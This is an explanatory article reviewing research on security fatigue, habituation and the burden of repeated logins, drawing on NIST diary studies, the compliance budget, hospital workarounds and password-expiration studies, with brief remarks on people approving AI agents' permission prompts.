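# Security fatigue and habituation to repeated authentication demands

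## What are repeated authentication demands, and how do fatigue and habituation differ?

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) interviewed computer users and defined security fatigue as weariness of computer security, or reluctance to deal with it. NIST summarised the study in 2016 in *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*. Habituation, by contrast, is the weakening of a response to a stimulus after repeated exposure to it. Both terms are used to explain why people who must log in, confirm and approve many times a day start to reuse passwords, look for ways round the rules or click without reading. Most of the research concerns passwords and browser warnings, but it is also relevant to the newer job of supervising AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf and occasionally stop for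 permission.

### One working day

An accounts clerk starts an ordinary workday by typing a password to unlock her computer, then enters a six-digit code from her phone to open the company's email. After a coffee break, she unlocks the screen with her fingerprint. At eleven she opens the payroll site, and a login request appears on her phone. She taps "approve". In the afternoon she pays a new supplier, and the bank's site requires her to log in again with a hardware key before it releases the money. Meanwhile, an AI agent is sorting invoices in another window. It stops a dozen times for permission to open a folder or send an email, and she clicks "allow" each time. At four o'clock her email login expires, and she logs in again with her password and a code.

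Authentication means proving to a system that you are the person you claim to be, using something you know (a password), have (a phone or a hardware key) or are (a fingerprint). A session is the period after a login during which the system accepts your actions without asking again. To maintain the session, the service issues a secret at login, and your software presents it from then on. A browser usually keeps this secret in a cookie, a small piece of stored data.

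Without sessions, the clerk would have to prove her identity at every step. NIST, which sets rules for logins to government systems in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), advises against this. In *Session Management*, NIST argues that people find continual logins so awkward that they resort to workarounds, such as letting software store the PIN that activates their login device. A login then no longer shows whether, or how recently, anyone meant to log in.

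Re-authentication means being asked to authenticate again during a session or at its end, usually because a set time has passed. An inactivity timeout ends the session when the user has done nothing for a while, and any activity resets it. This is what locked the clerk's screen. An overall timeout runs from the last login, however busy the user has been, and is what interrupted her at four o'clock. A successful re-authentication resets both. NIST's *Glossary* gives the purpose as confirming the user's continued presence and "intent to be authenticated". This covers the worker who has walked off without logging out, but not whether the person at the keyboard intends any particular action.

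Step-up authentication is a fresh or stronger authentication that a system demands because the requested action is sensitive, as with the new supplier. An approval prompt asks someone to allow or refuse an action with a click or keypress, without proof of identity. The agent's questions are approval prompts, so anyone sitting in the clerk's chair could have answered them. The clerk is the agent's overseer, a person who must approve its actions or can stop them.

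The request on her phone was a push prompt, a login request that the user approves or denies on the phone. It authenticates by showing that someone has the phone, but the user only has to tap, as with an approval prompt. Some systems therefore add number matching, which requires the user to enter or compare a number shown on the login screen in order to approve.

### How a step-up works

When the clerk pays the new supplier, the bank's software must establish whether her morning login is good enough and, if not, what kind of login would be. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, wrote a standard for this exchange, known by its number, RFC 9470. It extends OAuth, a scheme in which a program acts for a user by presenting an access token, a digital pass that a login server issues once the user has authenticated. Applied to the clerk's payment,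 the exchange has six steps:

1. Her payment app sends the request to the bank's payment service, together with the token from her earlier login.
2. The service examines the login behind the token, finds it too old or too weak, and refuses the request. Its reply carries the error code `insufficient_user_authentication` and one or both of two fields. `acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of login in order of preference, and `max_age` gives the greatest acceptable age of the login in seconds.
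3. The app sends her browser to the login server with the same requirements.
4. She authenticates with her hardware key. The login server issues a new token recording when she did so (`auth_time`) and which class of authentication she satisfied (`acr`).
5. The app repeats the request with the new token.
6. The service checks the new values and makes the payment.

A service that sets both requirements accepts a request at time *t* only if *t* − `auth_time` ≤ `max_age` and the token's `acr` is among the `acr_values`. In Bertocci and Campbell's sample token, the user authenticated two seconds before the login server issued the token, which stays valid for 2,800 seconds, almost 47 minutes. A service with no age limit would accept it for that whole time, but one that set `max_age` to 5, as in their example, would reject it once more than five seconds had passed since the login.

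Authentication age counts from the last "active" authentication, in which the user responded to a prompt. Renewing a token does not change `auth_time`, so when a sensitive request arrives after the age limit, the user has to stop work and log in again.

Bertocci and Campbell treat how often users must authenticate again as a policy decision for whoever runs the servers. They concede that operators are free to set requirements that users dislike or cannot meet. They also describe how prompts can multiply without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose an app gets a short-lived token for a sensitive action, such as a payment, and then uses it for routine work as well. The routine work now stops whenever that token expires. The app would do better to keep the older, weaker token for ordinary requests and save the new one for the payment. The number of prompts in a working day therefore depends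 on how the software manages its tokens as well as on the risk of what people are doing.

The step-up standard does not rank authentication methods from weaker to stronger. Each service lists the methods it will accept, and Bertocci and Campbell call the name "step up" a metaphor. They also warn that a malicious service could abuse its ability to show users a login prompt. This matters for people who answer prompts by reflex.

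### Cost, fatigue, habituation and routine

People commonly blame "fatigue" for whatever goes wrong after too many prompts. The word covers at least four effects, and a study that demonstrates one may have no bearing on the others.

The most obvious effect of an authentication demand is the time and effort it takes, including the interruption and the occasional mistyped password. This effect doesn't depend on repetition, since it is fully present at the first prompt. Researchers can measure it with a stopwatch, system logs or diaries. An employer can reduce it by asking less often or by accepting a fingerprint instead of a typed password. Researchers also describe a compliance budget, the limited effort a person will put into following an organisation's security rules before evading them. If such a budget exists, the time and effort matter even for people who don't resent security.

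Security fatigue is an attitude that develops through repeated demands over time. Reeves, Delfabbro and Calic (2021), in *Encouraging Employee Engagement With Cybersecurity*, class it as a form of work disengagement that follows overexposure to security tasks or training. Goel, Malik and Sinha, in *Security fatigue*, treat it as exhaustion combined with cynicism, and examined it using data from 298 full-time employees. Logins are among its sources. Norton, Ruhwanya and Ophoff (2025), in *Factors contributing to cybersecurity fatigue*, interviewed employees and identified repetitive access requests and too many security checks as contributors.

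People can feel and describe this weariness, so interviews and questionnaires are reasonable ways to study it. But a single questionnaire cannot show how it developed. According to *Study: 'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses* (Parker, 2026), a University at Albany account of the work by Goel and his co-authors, employees who disengage have often complied until constant demands wore them down. To observe that change, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after the demands increased.

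Security fatigue also differs from mental tiredness. Reeves (2022), in *Applying depletion theory and personal construct psychology to understand Cybersecurity Fatigue*, distinguishes attitudinal from cognitive fatigue, and fatigue with security actions from fatigue with security advice. When he repeated an earlier experiment in which mentally tired people had created weak passwords, his tired participants were as likely as the others to create a strong one. In a follow-up with 249 employees, those who chose their passwords systematically were more likely to reuse one when tired. Because these results are mixed, tiredness after a long shift is poor evidence that someone has become careless about security.

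Habituation affects attention, and people do not notice it happening. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) distinguish it from habit. Habituation is a nonassociative form of learning, meaning that the brain filters out a repeated stimulus without connecting it to any other stimulus or consequence, and it need not lead to any action. Habit is associative, and they adopt earlier psychologists' definition of it as "learned sequences of acts that have become automatic responses to specific cues". In the model of warnings they use, habituation belongs to the attention stage and habit to the behaviour stage, at the opposite end.

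The difference between fatigue and habituation determines what counts as evidence for each. Vance and colleagues point out that questionnaires are of little use for measuring habituation, because people may not know it is happening. Behaviour is an uncertain guide too. Researchers often record adherence, the share of risky requests that people refuse or warnings that they heed, but adherence can fall because people no longer see a warning or because they see it and disagree. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) criticised earlier research for only inferring habituation or using indirect measures like these. Direct evidence comes from brain scans or eye movements that show people looking less at a message as it recurs. When Vance and colleagues recorded both at once, the two closely agreed, which is useful because an eye tracker is far cheaper than a scanner.

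The fourth effect, automatic responding, is completing or approving a demand as a learned routine, without considering its content. It is close to what psychologists call a habit, and logins are well suited to forming one because they have a fixed cue, a fixed act and the reward of getting in. *Things that Make us Stupid*, a set of slides on security and usability, describes train drivers who became so used to leaving on a bell signal that they pulled away as soon as they heard it. The practice, nicknamed "Ding-ding, and away!", ended in 1980 after an accident that killed seven people. The drivers' attention to the bell had not faded, since hearing it prompted them to leave.

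A researcher can detect such a routine by changing something that should alter people's response and seeing whether they respond the same way anyway. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) did this with 67 customers of one bank in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*. The bank displayed a picture that each customer had chosen, and told customers to check for it before typing their passwords. When the researchers removed the picture, 23 of the 25 participants who were using their own accounts still typed their passwords. This establishes that people answer a password prompt without making the check they are supposed to make, but not that repetition is the reason. The study did not compare frequent with infrequent users, and some customers may never have made a practice of checking. Snyder, Kanich and Reiter (2016), in *The Effect of Repeated Login Prompts on Phishing Susceptibility*,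 set out to compare people who type their passwords more often with people who type them less.

A remedy for one of these effects can leave another unchanged or make it worse. NIST recommended countering fatigue with fewer and simpler security decisions, and with consistency wherever possible. Vance and colleagues favour countering habituation with messages that change their appearance, which is hard to reconcile with consistency. Telling people why security matters might improve their attitude, though Reeves warns that training can itself cause fatigue, and it is unclear how an explanation would change a process people are unaware of. A quicker login reduces the effort each demand takes but may make the routine even more automatic.

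Another way to address automatic responding is to keep the routine but make it safe. In *Conditioned-safe Ceremonies and a User Study of an Application to Web Authentication*, Karlof, Tygar and Wagner (2009) proposed login procedures that do this by relying on people's tendency to decide by rule rather than on constant vigilance. Number matching is similar in that a tap alone no longer completes the login, but it takes longer than a tap.

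### Acts and judgements

Much of the best evidence on repetition comes from security warnings, which differ from logins. In lecture slides on human factors, the computer scientist Nick Hopper divides security interactions into authentications, which prove that a person may have access, warnings, which inform people of the consequences of an action, and configurations, which let them set policy. A warning requires a person to judge whether to stop or continue, so someone who no longer reads it will sometimes choose wrongly. A password prompt rarely requires that judgement, because entering the password is nearly always the right response.

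People can't tune out a password prompt as they can a warning, because they must type the password before they can continue working. But they can pay less attention to everything around the password box, such as the site's address or the payee's name. A finding that people look less and less at a repeated warning therefore applies to a login only if the login screen contains something they ought to check. When a clerk unlocks her own computer after coffee, there is almost nothing to check, so typing the password by reflex does little harm. Responding by reflex can do a great deal of harm on a forged banking page, or when a push prompt arrives for a login she never started.

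The difference also limits what automation can do. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* suggests that it may be wise to remove the person from security decisions that software is likely to make better, as antivirus programs did when they began to quarantine infected files without asking. Authentication cannot be automated in the same way because it requires proof of identity rather than a judgement, and that proof has to come from the person or something the person carries.

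The agent's approval prompts are much more like warnings than logins, so the research on warnings applies to them most directly. If the clerk's employer required her to touch the fingerprint reader before each "allow", the prompt would also authenticate her. The system could then record who approved the email, when and by what method, but she would still have to read the email to know whether it should go out.

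## How often are people asked to authenticate, and what does it cost them?

The accounts clerk authenticated six times in her working day, but real office workers may do so about four times as often. Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014), in *Authentication Diary Study*, asked NIST employees to write down every time they had to prove their identity to a person or a system over 24 hours. Twenty-three people recorded 528 events, an average of 23 each, with individual counts ranging from 4 to 40.

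### One day at NIST

Twenty-five people volunteered in response to an email. Twenty-three kept usable diaries, all on the same day, and 22 gave an interview of about an hour within a month. For each authentication event, they noted the time, place, device, system, any memory aid, and anything that went wrong, and rated their frustration from 1 to 5. Few of them were ordinary office workers. Thirteen were researchers with a background in computer science, two were system administrators, and only two were support staff. The volunteers may also have felt more strongly about logins than colleagues who ignored the email.

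Of the 528 events, 227 were logins to the participant's own computer, the NIST network or a remote computer. Another 133 were for software and websites, 52 for email and 49 for doors and gates. Only 28 were phone logins, little more than one per person. The busiest time was around nine in the morning, with smaller peaks later in the morning and in the early afternoon.

Problems occurred in 48 events (9.1%). Half were mistyped passwords, and in seven more the participant used the wrong password. Most people tried again immediately. Five of the problems came from one participant, who kept closing a login box without knowing why it had appeared. A fault in NIST's smart-card software was producing boxes that needed no response. Closing them was correct, but it also gave the participant practice at dismissing security prompts without finding out what they were for.

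The average of 23 is probably too low. NIST had partial single sign-on, in which one login opens several programs, and participants could not record logins that happened out of sight. They also left out some events that they must have noticed. Everyone who worked on the main campus had to show a badge to a guard at the gate, but 7 of the 20 people who recorded events on NIST premises did not mention it. Some of them may not have thought of this as authentication. The forms may also have limited the counts, because the packet had room for 40 entries and the highest count was 40, although participants could ask for more forms or use a spreadsheet.

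Before the diary day, many participants asked for extra forms because they expected to fill the ones they had. Afterwards several were surprised at how few logins they had recorded, and only a few had guessed too low. Steves and colleagues suggest that bad experiences make logins seem more numerous and laborious than they are. They also suggest that keeping a diary may have changed what people did, since a few locked their screens more conscientiously than usual, but that would have raised the count, so it cannot explain why people guessed too high.

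Another possibility is that the diaries were incomplete and the guesses were more accurate than they seemed. The researchers concluded from the interviews that people often log in by rote until something goes wrong, which is the automatic responding described earlier. Someone who logs in without noticing is likely to forget to write it down.

Other counts differ mainly because researchers counted different things. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014), a shorter account of the NIST study, cites a 2007 study in which Florêncio and Herley used a browser toolbar and found that people entered about eight passwords a day. The NIST diaries contain roughly 17 events per person involving a password. Much of the difference could come from screen locks and programs outside the browser, which a toolbar cannot record.

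In *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, Mare, Baker and Gummeson (2016) had 26 people keep a digital diary on a wearable device that covered doors and cars as well as computers and phones. On average, a quarter of participants' authentications used a physical object such as a car key. When a NIST participant recorded unlocking a car, Steves and colleagues removed the entry, reasoning that a key does not prove who is holding it. The two methods would therefore give different totals for the same person on the same day.

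The two studies' findings are closer on how often authentication fails. Mare and colleagues found that many types of authentication rejected the rightful user in 3% to 12% of attempts (the false reject rate). At 23 attempts a day, that is roughly one to three rejections. The NIST participants reported an average of two problems each. Both studies also found large differences between people, so an employer who wants to know the burden on its own staff would have to measure it.

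### Seconds at the keyboard

Card, Moran and Newell published keystroke-level modelling in 1980, a way to estimate how long a practised user needs for a task. The analyst breaks the task into small physical and mental actions, gives each a standard time and adds up the times. Steves and colleagues applied the method to a web email login with a username and password of eight characters each. In their version, the user opens a bookmark, clicks on each field before typing in it, and clicks a button to submit.

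| Action | Number | Seconds each | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing mentally or recalling something | 3 | 1.35 | 4.05 |
| Moving the pointer to a target | 4 | 1.10 | 4.40 |
| Clicking | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Moving hands between keyboard and mouse | 5 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Typing a character | 16 | 0.22 | 3.52 |
| **Whole login** | | | **14.77** |

The researchers also modelled the login with CogTool, a program that adjusts pointing times for each target's distance and size, and got 13.2 seconds. With a password manager that filled in both fields, the two estimates fell to 5.7 and 4.6 seconds. Opening the password manager takes about ten seconds, but the user saves that much time by the second login.

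Sasse and colleagues give lower figures for the same comparison: 10 seconds for a username and a password that meets the organisation's policy, and about 4 seconds with the password manager. They do not list the steps behind these figures, but small differences in procedure can change the total by several seconds. If the user in the table moved to the password field with the Tab key and submitted with Enter, the total would drop to 11.4 seconds.

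Logging in 23 times a day takes just under four minutes at 10 seconds per login, or about five and a half minutes at 14 seconds. A password manager would cut the total to two minutes or less.

These sums treat every event in the diaries as a full web login, which exaggerates the typing. On a locked computer, the username is already filled in. By the standard times in the table, moving the hands to the keyboard, recalling an eight-character password, typing it and pressing Enter takes 3.7 seconds. Showing a badge involves no typing. On the other hand, the model assumes a skilled user who makes no mistakes, and participants had trouble with about one event in eleven.

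Recalling and typing the password takes 3.1 of the 14.8 seconds, while pointing, clicking and moving the hands takes nearly half. Shortening a password from 15 characters to eight would save a practised typist only about a second and a half.

Both diary studies predate passkeys. A passkey is a secret key stored on a phone or laptop, which the user unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. It removes the password and often the username, along with the mistyping that caused half the problems at NIST, but the user still has to stop and respond. Fingerprint readers were already in use at NIST, where four participants used them in 16 events. One participant had to moisturise a finger before the reader would recognise it. When the reader still failed, the participant could not unlock the machine, having forgotten the password through lack of practice.

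### Losing the thread

One of the participants' most common complaints was about the screen lock, although unlocking takes hardly any time. NIST set its computers to lock after 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse input. The diaries do not separate unlocking from other logins, but the two categories most likely to include it, the NIST network and the participant's own computer, add up to 186 events, or about eight per person. Even if all of these were unlocks, at 3.7 seconds each they would have taken half a minute a day. Participants gave both categories low average frustration ratings, below 2 on the five-point scale. Yet ten people complained about the lock in their interviews.

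One reason is that the timer measures typing, which is a poor guide to whether anyone is there. The screen locks on an employee who has spent fifteen minutes reading a printed page or working out a problem at the desk, just as it does on one who has gone to lunch. Several participants said that the screen locked while they were sitting in front of it, thinking. Another described a talk to an audience of 150 during which the screen locked, and the speaker had to log in, restart the presentation and find the right place among 120 slides.

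A login also strains memory while the user is trying to keep in mind what they were about to do. Some participants told Sasse and colleagues that they had logged in, forgotten why, and needed considerable time to get back to their task. One recalled leaving the desk to fetch a login device from a bag, meeting a colleague in the hallway and talking for a while. After returning and logging in, the participant no longer clearly remembered the message they had meant to send. A few people preferred looking for a written password to trying to recall it, even if the search took minutes. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher on multitasking whom the team consulted, suspected that people notice how disruptive a login is because someone else imposes it, but play down the disruption from interruptions they choose.

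The size of this harm is much harder to estimate. Sasse and colleagues state that switching tasks impairs concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes, but they did not measure this themselves and credit the finding to a 2003 review by the psychologist Stephen Monsell. It is hard to believe that this applies to every login, because 23 logins spread over a day would then impair concentration for almost all of a person's working time. It is more plausible that only a few logins do much harm.

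Even a few interruptions could take more time than the typing. If one login in ten makes someone lose their train of thought, and recovering it takes five minutes, a person who logs in 23 times a day loses eleven and a half minutes, about twice the highest estimate for typing. If recovery takes only thirty seconds, the loss is little more than a minute a day and the typing matters more. The argument that frequent logins waste time depends heavily on how long recovery takes. Measuring that would mean interrupting people at known points in a task and timing how long they take to get back to where they were.

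Steves and colleagues tried to score the disruption from each event by combining the participant's frustration rating, an interviewer's judgement, and a formula based on the outcome, any problem and the effort of entry. By this score, 88% of events were mildly disruptive, 8% moderately and 4% very. These proportions are only weak evidence that a few logins cause most of the disruption, because the researchers admit that they chose the formula's values without supporting data. As they describe it, the formula even moves an event one point closer to "no impact" when the participant mistypes a password.

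In one extreme case, a participant restoring a failed network device found that the restoration had brought back a very old password, and needed two or three hours to work out which one. Part of NIST's network was down in the meantime. The delay took that participant as long as ordinary logins take over at least a month of working days, not counting the time lost by colleagues who could not work.

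### Logins that people avoid

Participants planned their work around logging in. Many grouped tasks that needed the same system so that one login would cover them all. Others logged in early when they expected something urgent, because connecting from home could mean waiting up to half an hour for security updates.

Participants kept sessions alive by moving the mouse or repeatedly pressing the "check mail" button. One described having to "set a timer in your head" to touch the keyboard every ten minutes, which replaces one interruption with another. Participants joked about software that imitates mouse movements. One knew of a five-dollar device that does the same, but preferred not to cheat. Some printed documents or took notes on paper so that a locked session would not matter.

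Most also used aids that made each login easier. Sixteen of the 23 wrote passwords down on paper or in a file, twelve let a browser or similar program store them, and five used a password manager. NIST's rules did not forbid writing passwords down as long as staff kept them safe.

Two participants stopped using NIST laptops because disk encryption required an extra login, and another had never wanted one for the same reason. According to Sasse and colleagues, staff who refused a laptop were out of contact on business trips, and their coworkers waited several days for answers they needed for their own work.

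Working from home required the most elaborate login. Staff first entered a username, a PIN and a six-digit code from a token, a small device whose code changed every 60 seconds. They then entered a username and password. If the code expired while the system was processing it, they had to start again. One participant sometimes needed three attempts. Across the diaries, frustration averaged about 1.6 for logins that required one or two items and about 2.3 for those that required three or four. The ratings are rough, partly because the form labelled the middle of the scale "neutral" and some participants seem to have used it to mean moderate frustration.

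Several people responded by checking email less often when they were away from the office, or by leaving evening work until the next day. One said that a passing idea or a quick email had to wait for "that sort of block of time where a log-in is worth it". Two avoided travelling. Another no longer wrote software with people at other institutions, because the security rules made sharing it so difficult. This participant said the real loss was the work that became impossible, "not that I waste a few seconds typing in a password".

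Steves and colleagues conclude that when a login took too much effort, the participants sacrificed their own productivity rather than NIST's security. Staff had good reason to say so, even in anonymous diaries, because their employer ran the study. Their accounts of lost work are also only estimates of what they would otherwise have done, and nobody compared their output with that of colleagues who had fewer logins.

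Login counts leave out the logins that people decide against. The participant who waited for a worthwhile block of time recorded four events, the fewest of anyone, and rated them at the lowest level of frustration. An employer who relied on login records alone would have taken this participant for the least burdened person in the study. Another participant, who spoke of trying not to log in very often, recorded 11 events. Avoidance does not always produce a low count, since one of those who gave up a laptop still recorded 34. A single day is also too short to show why any of these totals was high or low.

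## When does the burden lead people to take risky shortcuts?

The NIST employees who kept login diaries mostly coped with burdensome logins by giving up some of their own work, but people in other workplaces break security rules instead. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) drew on interviews with 126 employees of a large energy company in Britain and the United States. Half shared passwords when a colleague needed quick access to a system, and 53% had put data they considered sensitive on their own unencrypted USB drives. They knew this broke company policy but felt that getting the job done or helping a colleague justified it.

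### The compliance budget

Two of these researchers had already helped develop an explanation. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended on the drawbacks and benefits they expected compliance to have for themselves and for the company. Anticipated drawbacks mattered as well as actual ones. Someone who once lost a morning to a faulty encrypted drive may therefore avoid using it even when it would have worked.

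Beautement and his co-authors concluded that people have a limited amount of effort to spend on an organisation's rules, and that it should be managed like money. A simple inequality captures the idea. If *c* is the cost of a demand as the employee sees it, *b* is its benefit and *B* is the budget, the employee goes along with the *k*th demand as long as

(*c*₁ − *b*₁) + (*c*₂ − *b*₂) + … + (*c*ₖ − *b*ₖ) ≤ *B*

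We cannot work out a value for *B*, or even a unit, from seventeen interviews. Sasse's lecture slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, list physical and mental effort, delays, failed attempts, having to restart a task, and the risk of getting less work done as parts of the burden. They add that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that it accumulates over tasks. If so, the NIST participants who overestimated how often they logged in were using up their budgets at the rate they estimated rather than the lower rate their diaries showed.

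Because all security demands draw on one budget, a new demand can lead someone to break an unrelated rule. Suppose the accounts clerk will tolerate 20 minutes of security tasks a day. Her logins take 14 minutes, and moving files on the company's encrypted drive takes five. Her employer then makes the screen lock sooner, which adds three minutes and puts her over the limit. She has to unlock the screen to work, but she can skip the encrypted drive or the AI agent's approval prompts, which some developers switch off altogether. If she starts using her own drive, the stricter lock has put the company's files at risk in a way that won't appear in the login records.

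Beautement and colleagues thought that an organisation could shift the point at which people stop complying if it understood how they decide. *Human factors* (2009), a Pelican Crossing column on the compliance budget, explains that the burden also varies from person to person and from hour to hour. One of its examples is a worker who logs in to six machines with six usernames and six passwords, all of which change every month.

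Urgency strongly influences whether people take risky shortcuts. Kirlappos and his co-authors gave 1,256 energy company employees a scenario where a team had to share a large set of files before a deadline, but some members did not have permission to open them and getting it would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to everyone on the team's mailing list. All four options broke the rules, so this figure does not estimate how many people would break them. The people who chose to email the files also rated that option the second most risky, at four out of five, so they were aware of the risk. In their comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and a security breach as merely possible.

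Threats of punishment probably have less influence, since companies rarely carry them out. One of the three researchers had studied a company that declared any breach of its main security rules grounds for instant dismissal. Enforcing that policy would have meant dismissing half the workforce every month.

People also take shortcuts for reasons other than running out of willingness to comply. Employees of the energy company used their own drives because the encrypted ones were too small for the files, and wrote passwords down because they had too many to remember. Others mistakenly thought that a Windows password protected the files on a stolen laptop, when it only controlled who could log in. Quicker logins would not have helped with the drives or the laptops.

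People who break one security rule do not necessarily stop caring about security. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020) describes research at University College London on employees who improvise something close to the secure behaviour their employer wants. Some staff at an energy company did this by wiping their own USB drives after transferring files, but they did not know how easily someone who found a drive could recover the deleted data.

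### Open sessions in hospitals

Hospital staff move between shared computers all day, often with a patient waiting, so inactivity timeouts can force them to log in again at almost every stop. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith, Blythe and Kothari, 2015) draws on interviews with and observations of hundreds of medical workers, and on conversations with 19 security and IT specialists. Staff wrote passwords on notes stuck to equipment. Some computers had sensors that logged users out when they left, and staff covered these with styrofoam cups to stay logged in. One medical team had its most junior member press the space bar on everyone's keyboard to keep the sessions open. Clinicians also left their sessions logged in for the next person as a professional courtesy.

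These workarounds defeat the purpose of re-authentication. When a nurse uses a colleague's open session, the system records her actions under the colleague's name. A strict timeout can also be worse than a lenient one if it leads staff to bypass it. An abandoned computer with a 30-minute timeout locks after half an hour, but one with a five-minute timeout may stay open all night if staff find the timeout unbearable and cover the sensor.

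Office workers use similar tricks, including the mouse-moving gadgets that came up at NIST and the toy "dipping birds" in Sasse's slides, which peck at the keyboard. In both settings, people are evading the timeout itself, so a longer timeout or a faster way to log back in should reduce the temptation. Employees at the energy company, by contrast, shared passwords because it "would take ages" to change a colleague's permissions, and fewer login prompts would not have fixed that delay.

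Koppel and his co-authors collected examples showing that medical staff defeat timeouts in many ways, but they did not measure how many staff do this or how short a timeout has to be before they start.

### Forced password changes

Organisations have long required people to change their passwords every few months so that a stolen password would stop working. Researchers have studied this requirement more thoroughly than most, and can examine the passwords people chose instead of relying on what people say about them.

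For *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) obtained the password histories of 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina. The university required a new password every three months and banned reusing an old one for a year. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a special character. The accounts gave access to email and payroll, so their owners had good reason to choose carefully.

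The researchers received only hashes, scrambled versions of the passwords that a computer can check a guess against but cannot simply reverse. They used standard cracking programs to recover 31,075 of the 51,141 passwords. They then tested how easily an attacker who knew one password for an account could find a later one:

1. They compiled 534 small changes that people might make, such as turning `tar!heel1` into `tar!heel2`, or `dance#7` into `dance#78`.
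2. They combined these into sequences of up to three changes.
3. They used four-fifths of the accounts to learn which sequences worked most often. Finding the perfect order in which to try them is computationally intractable, but a method that repeatedly picks the sequence explaining the most remaining passwords comes close enough.
4. They tried the sequences in that order on the other fifth of the accounts, and repeated the process until they had tested every account.

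This attack found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. It works when the attacker has the hash of the new password or a file encrypted with it, and can make millions of guesses. Websites usually lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but this offered limited protection. With a list of the 50 most successful single changes, an attacker would get into 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten.

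The 41% applies to the 7,752 accounts for which the researchers had cracked at least one password that the owner later changed. Owners of the other accounts may have chosen their passwords more carefully. Even if none of those accounts had been vulnerable, the attack would have succeeded against about 31% of the original 10,374 accounts.

People who had made small changes before tended to do so again. The success rate rose to 63% among accounts in which an earlier password change had followed one of the sequences. The researchers also divided the accounts into fifths by estimated password strength. As expected, the weakest fifth was the most vulnerable, at 54%. The next fifth was the safest, at 22%, but the rate rose to between 40% and 44% in the three strongest fifths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who had worked hard on a good password were unwilling to do so again, though they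 say this needs further testing. If they are right, stricter rules about what a password must contain make regular changes less useful.

Even if everyone chose a completely new password each time, regular changes would gain little against guessing. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, worked out the benefit and judged it minor at best. Suppose that an attacker has time to try every possible password once in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. If the owner picks a new one at random every three months, the attacker can cover only a quarter of the possibilities before each change, and the new password may be one that the attacker has already tried. The chance of success over the year is

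1 − (1 − 1/4)⁴ ≈ 68%

If an attacker can try every possible password in a year, monthly changes reduce the chance of a correct guess from 100% to 65%, and no number of changes can bring it below 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. Against a slower attacker, who can try only a tenth of the possibilities in a year, quarterly changes reduce the chance from 10% to 9.6%. Changing a password locks out a thief who wants to keep reading the owner's email for months, but it does nothing against one who does all the damage on the first day.

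None of this establishes that regular password changes make accounts less safe overall. A 2012 post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, *Paper: The Security of Password Expiration*, pointed out that nobody had data comparing how often attackers broke into accounts under different policies. Zhang and his co-authors also had no comparable passwords from a system without forced changes, so they could not test whether such changes lead people to choose weaker ones. *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, by Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues, later reported two online surveys. People whose employers forced them to change passwords did not report habits that would make their accounts much less secure, but the ways they created replacements suggested that the new passwords were no stronger than the old. On this evidence, it is clearer that regular changes waste effort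 than that they cause harm.

Official advice changed accordingly. In 2015, CESG, then the information security arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, advised against regular password changes because they inconvenienced users. In 2017, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* said that services should not require periodic changes. The 2025 edition replaced "should not" with "shall not", which prohibits the practice for services that follow the guidelines. They must still force a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised.

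This history applies only partly to repeated logins. When people are forced to change a password, they have to invent and memorise a new one, and they can satisfy the rule with a trivial edit. When they log in repeatedly, they use the same password or fingerprint every time, so it can't get weaker in that way. Their shortcuts are instead to save the password where others can find it, share it, or keep the session from ending.

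### What the NIST interviews found

The NIST study of security fatigue comes closer to showing people's reasons than a password history, which can't show whether its owner was tired of security, good at saving effort or short of ideas. Stanton, Theofanos and their colleagues had people talk about security at length in 40 semi-structured interviews, where the interviewer works from a list of questions but can follow up on the answers. They asked about online shopping and banking, computer security, and security icons, tools and terms.

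NIST's interviewers did not ask about fatigue, yet more than half of the participants alluded to it. This is a strength of the study because participants could not have been agreeing with an interviewer's suggestion. The researchers identified resignation, loss of control, fatalism, playing down risks and avoiding decisions. Some participants said they were not important enough for anyone to want their information. Others thought security was the job of their bank or an online store, or asked how they could protect themselves when large organisations could not. Complaints about authentication were also common. One participant was tired of remembering usernames and passwords, and another resented having to remember "useless information" such as PINs.

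The study appeared in October 2016, but its interviews took place between January and March 2011 in the Washington area and central Pennsylvania, according to BreachExchange's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*. The interviews therefore describe people struggling with passwords and warnings before approving logins on a phone became routine. As CyberScoop noted, the participants were not a representative sample of the US population, so "more than half" is not a reliable estimate of how common fatigue is.

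The interviews also cannot show that frequent prompts cause fatigue, because the researchers did not vary the number of prompts or compare people who faced many with people who faced few. Authentication was only one of several complaints. In a passage quoted in the Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches*, the researchers blame the need to be constantly alert, the number of protective measures and the difficulty of understanding security. An employer could halve the number of logins without making security easier to understand or reducing the need to be alert. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since someone who has never believed that hackers would target them is likely to find every login tiresome from the start.

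### Tired or sensible?

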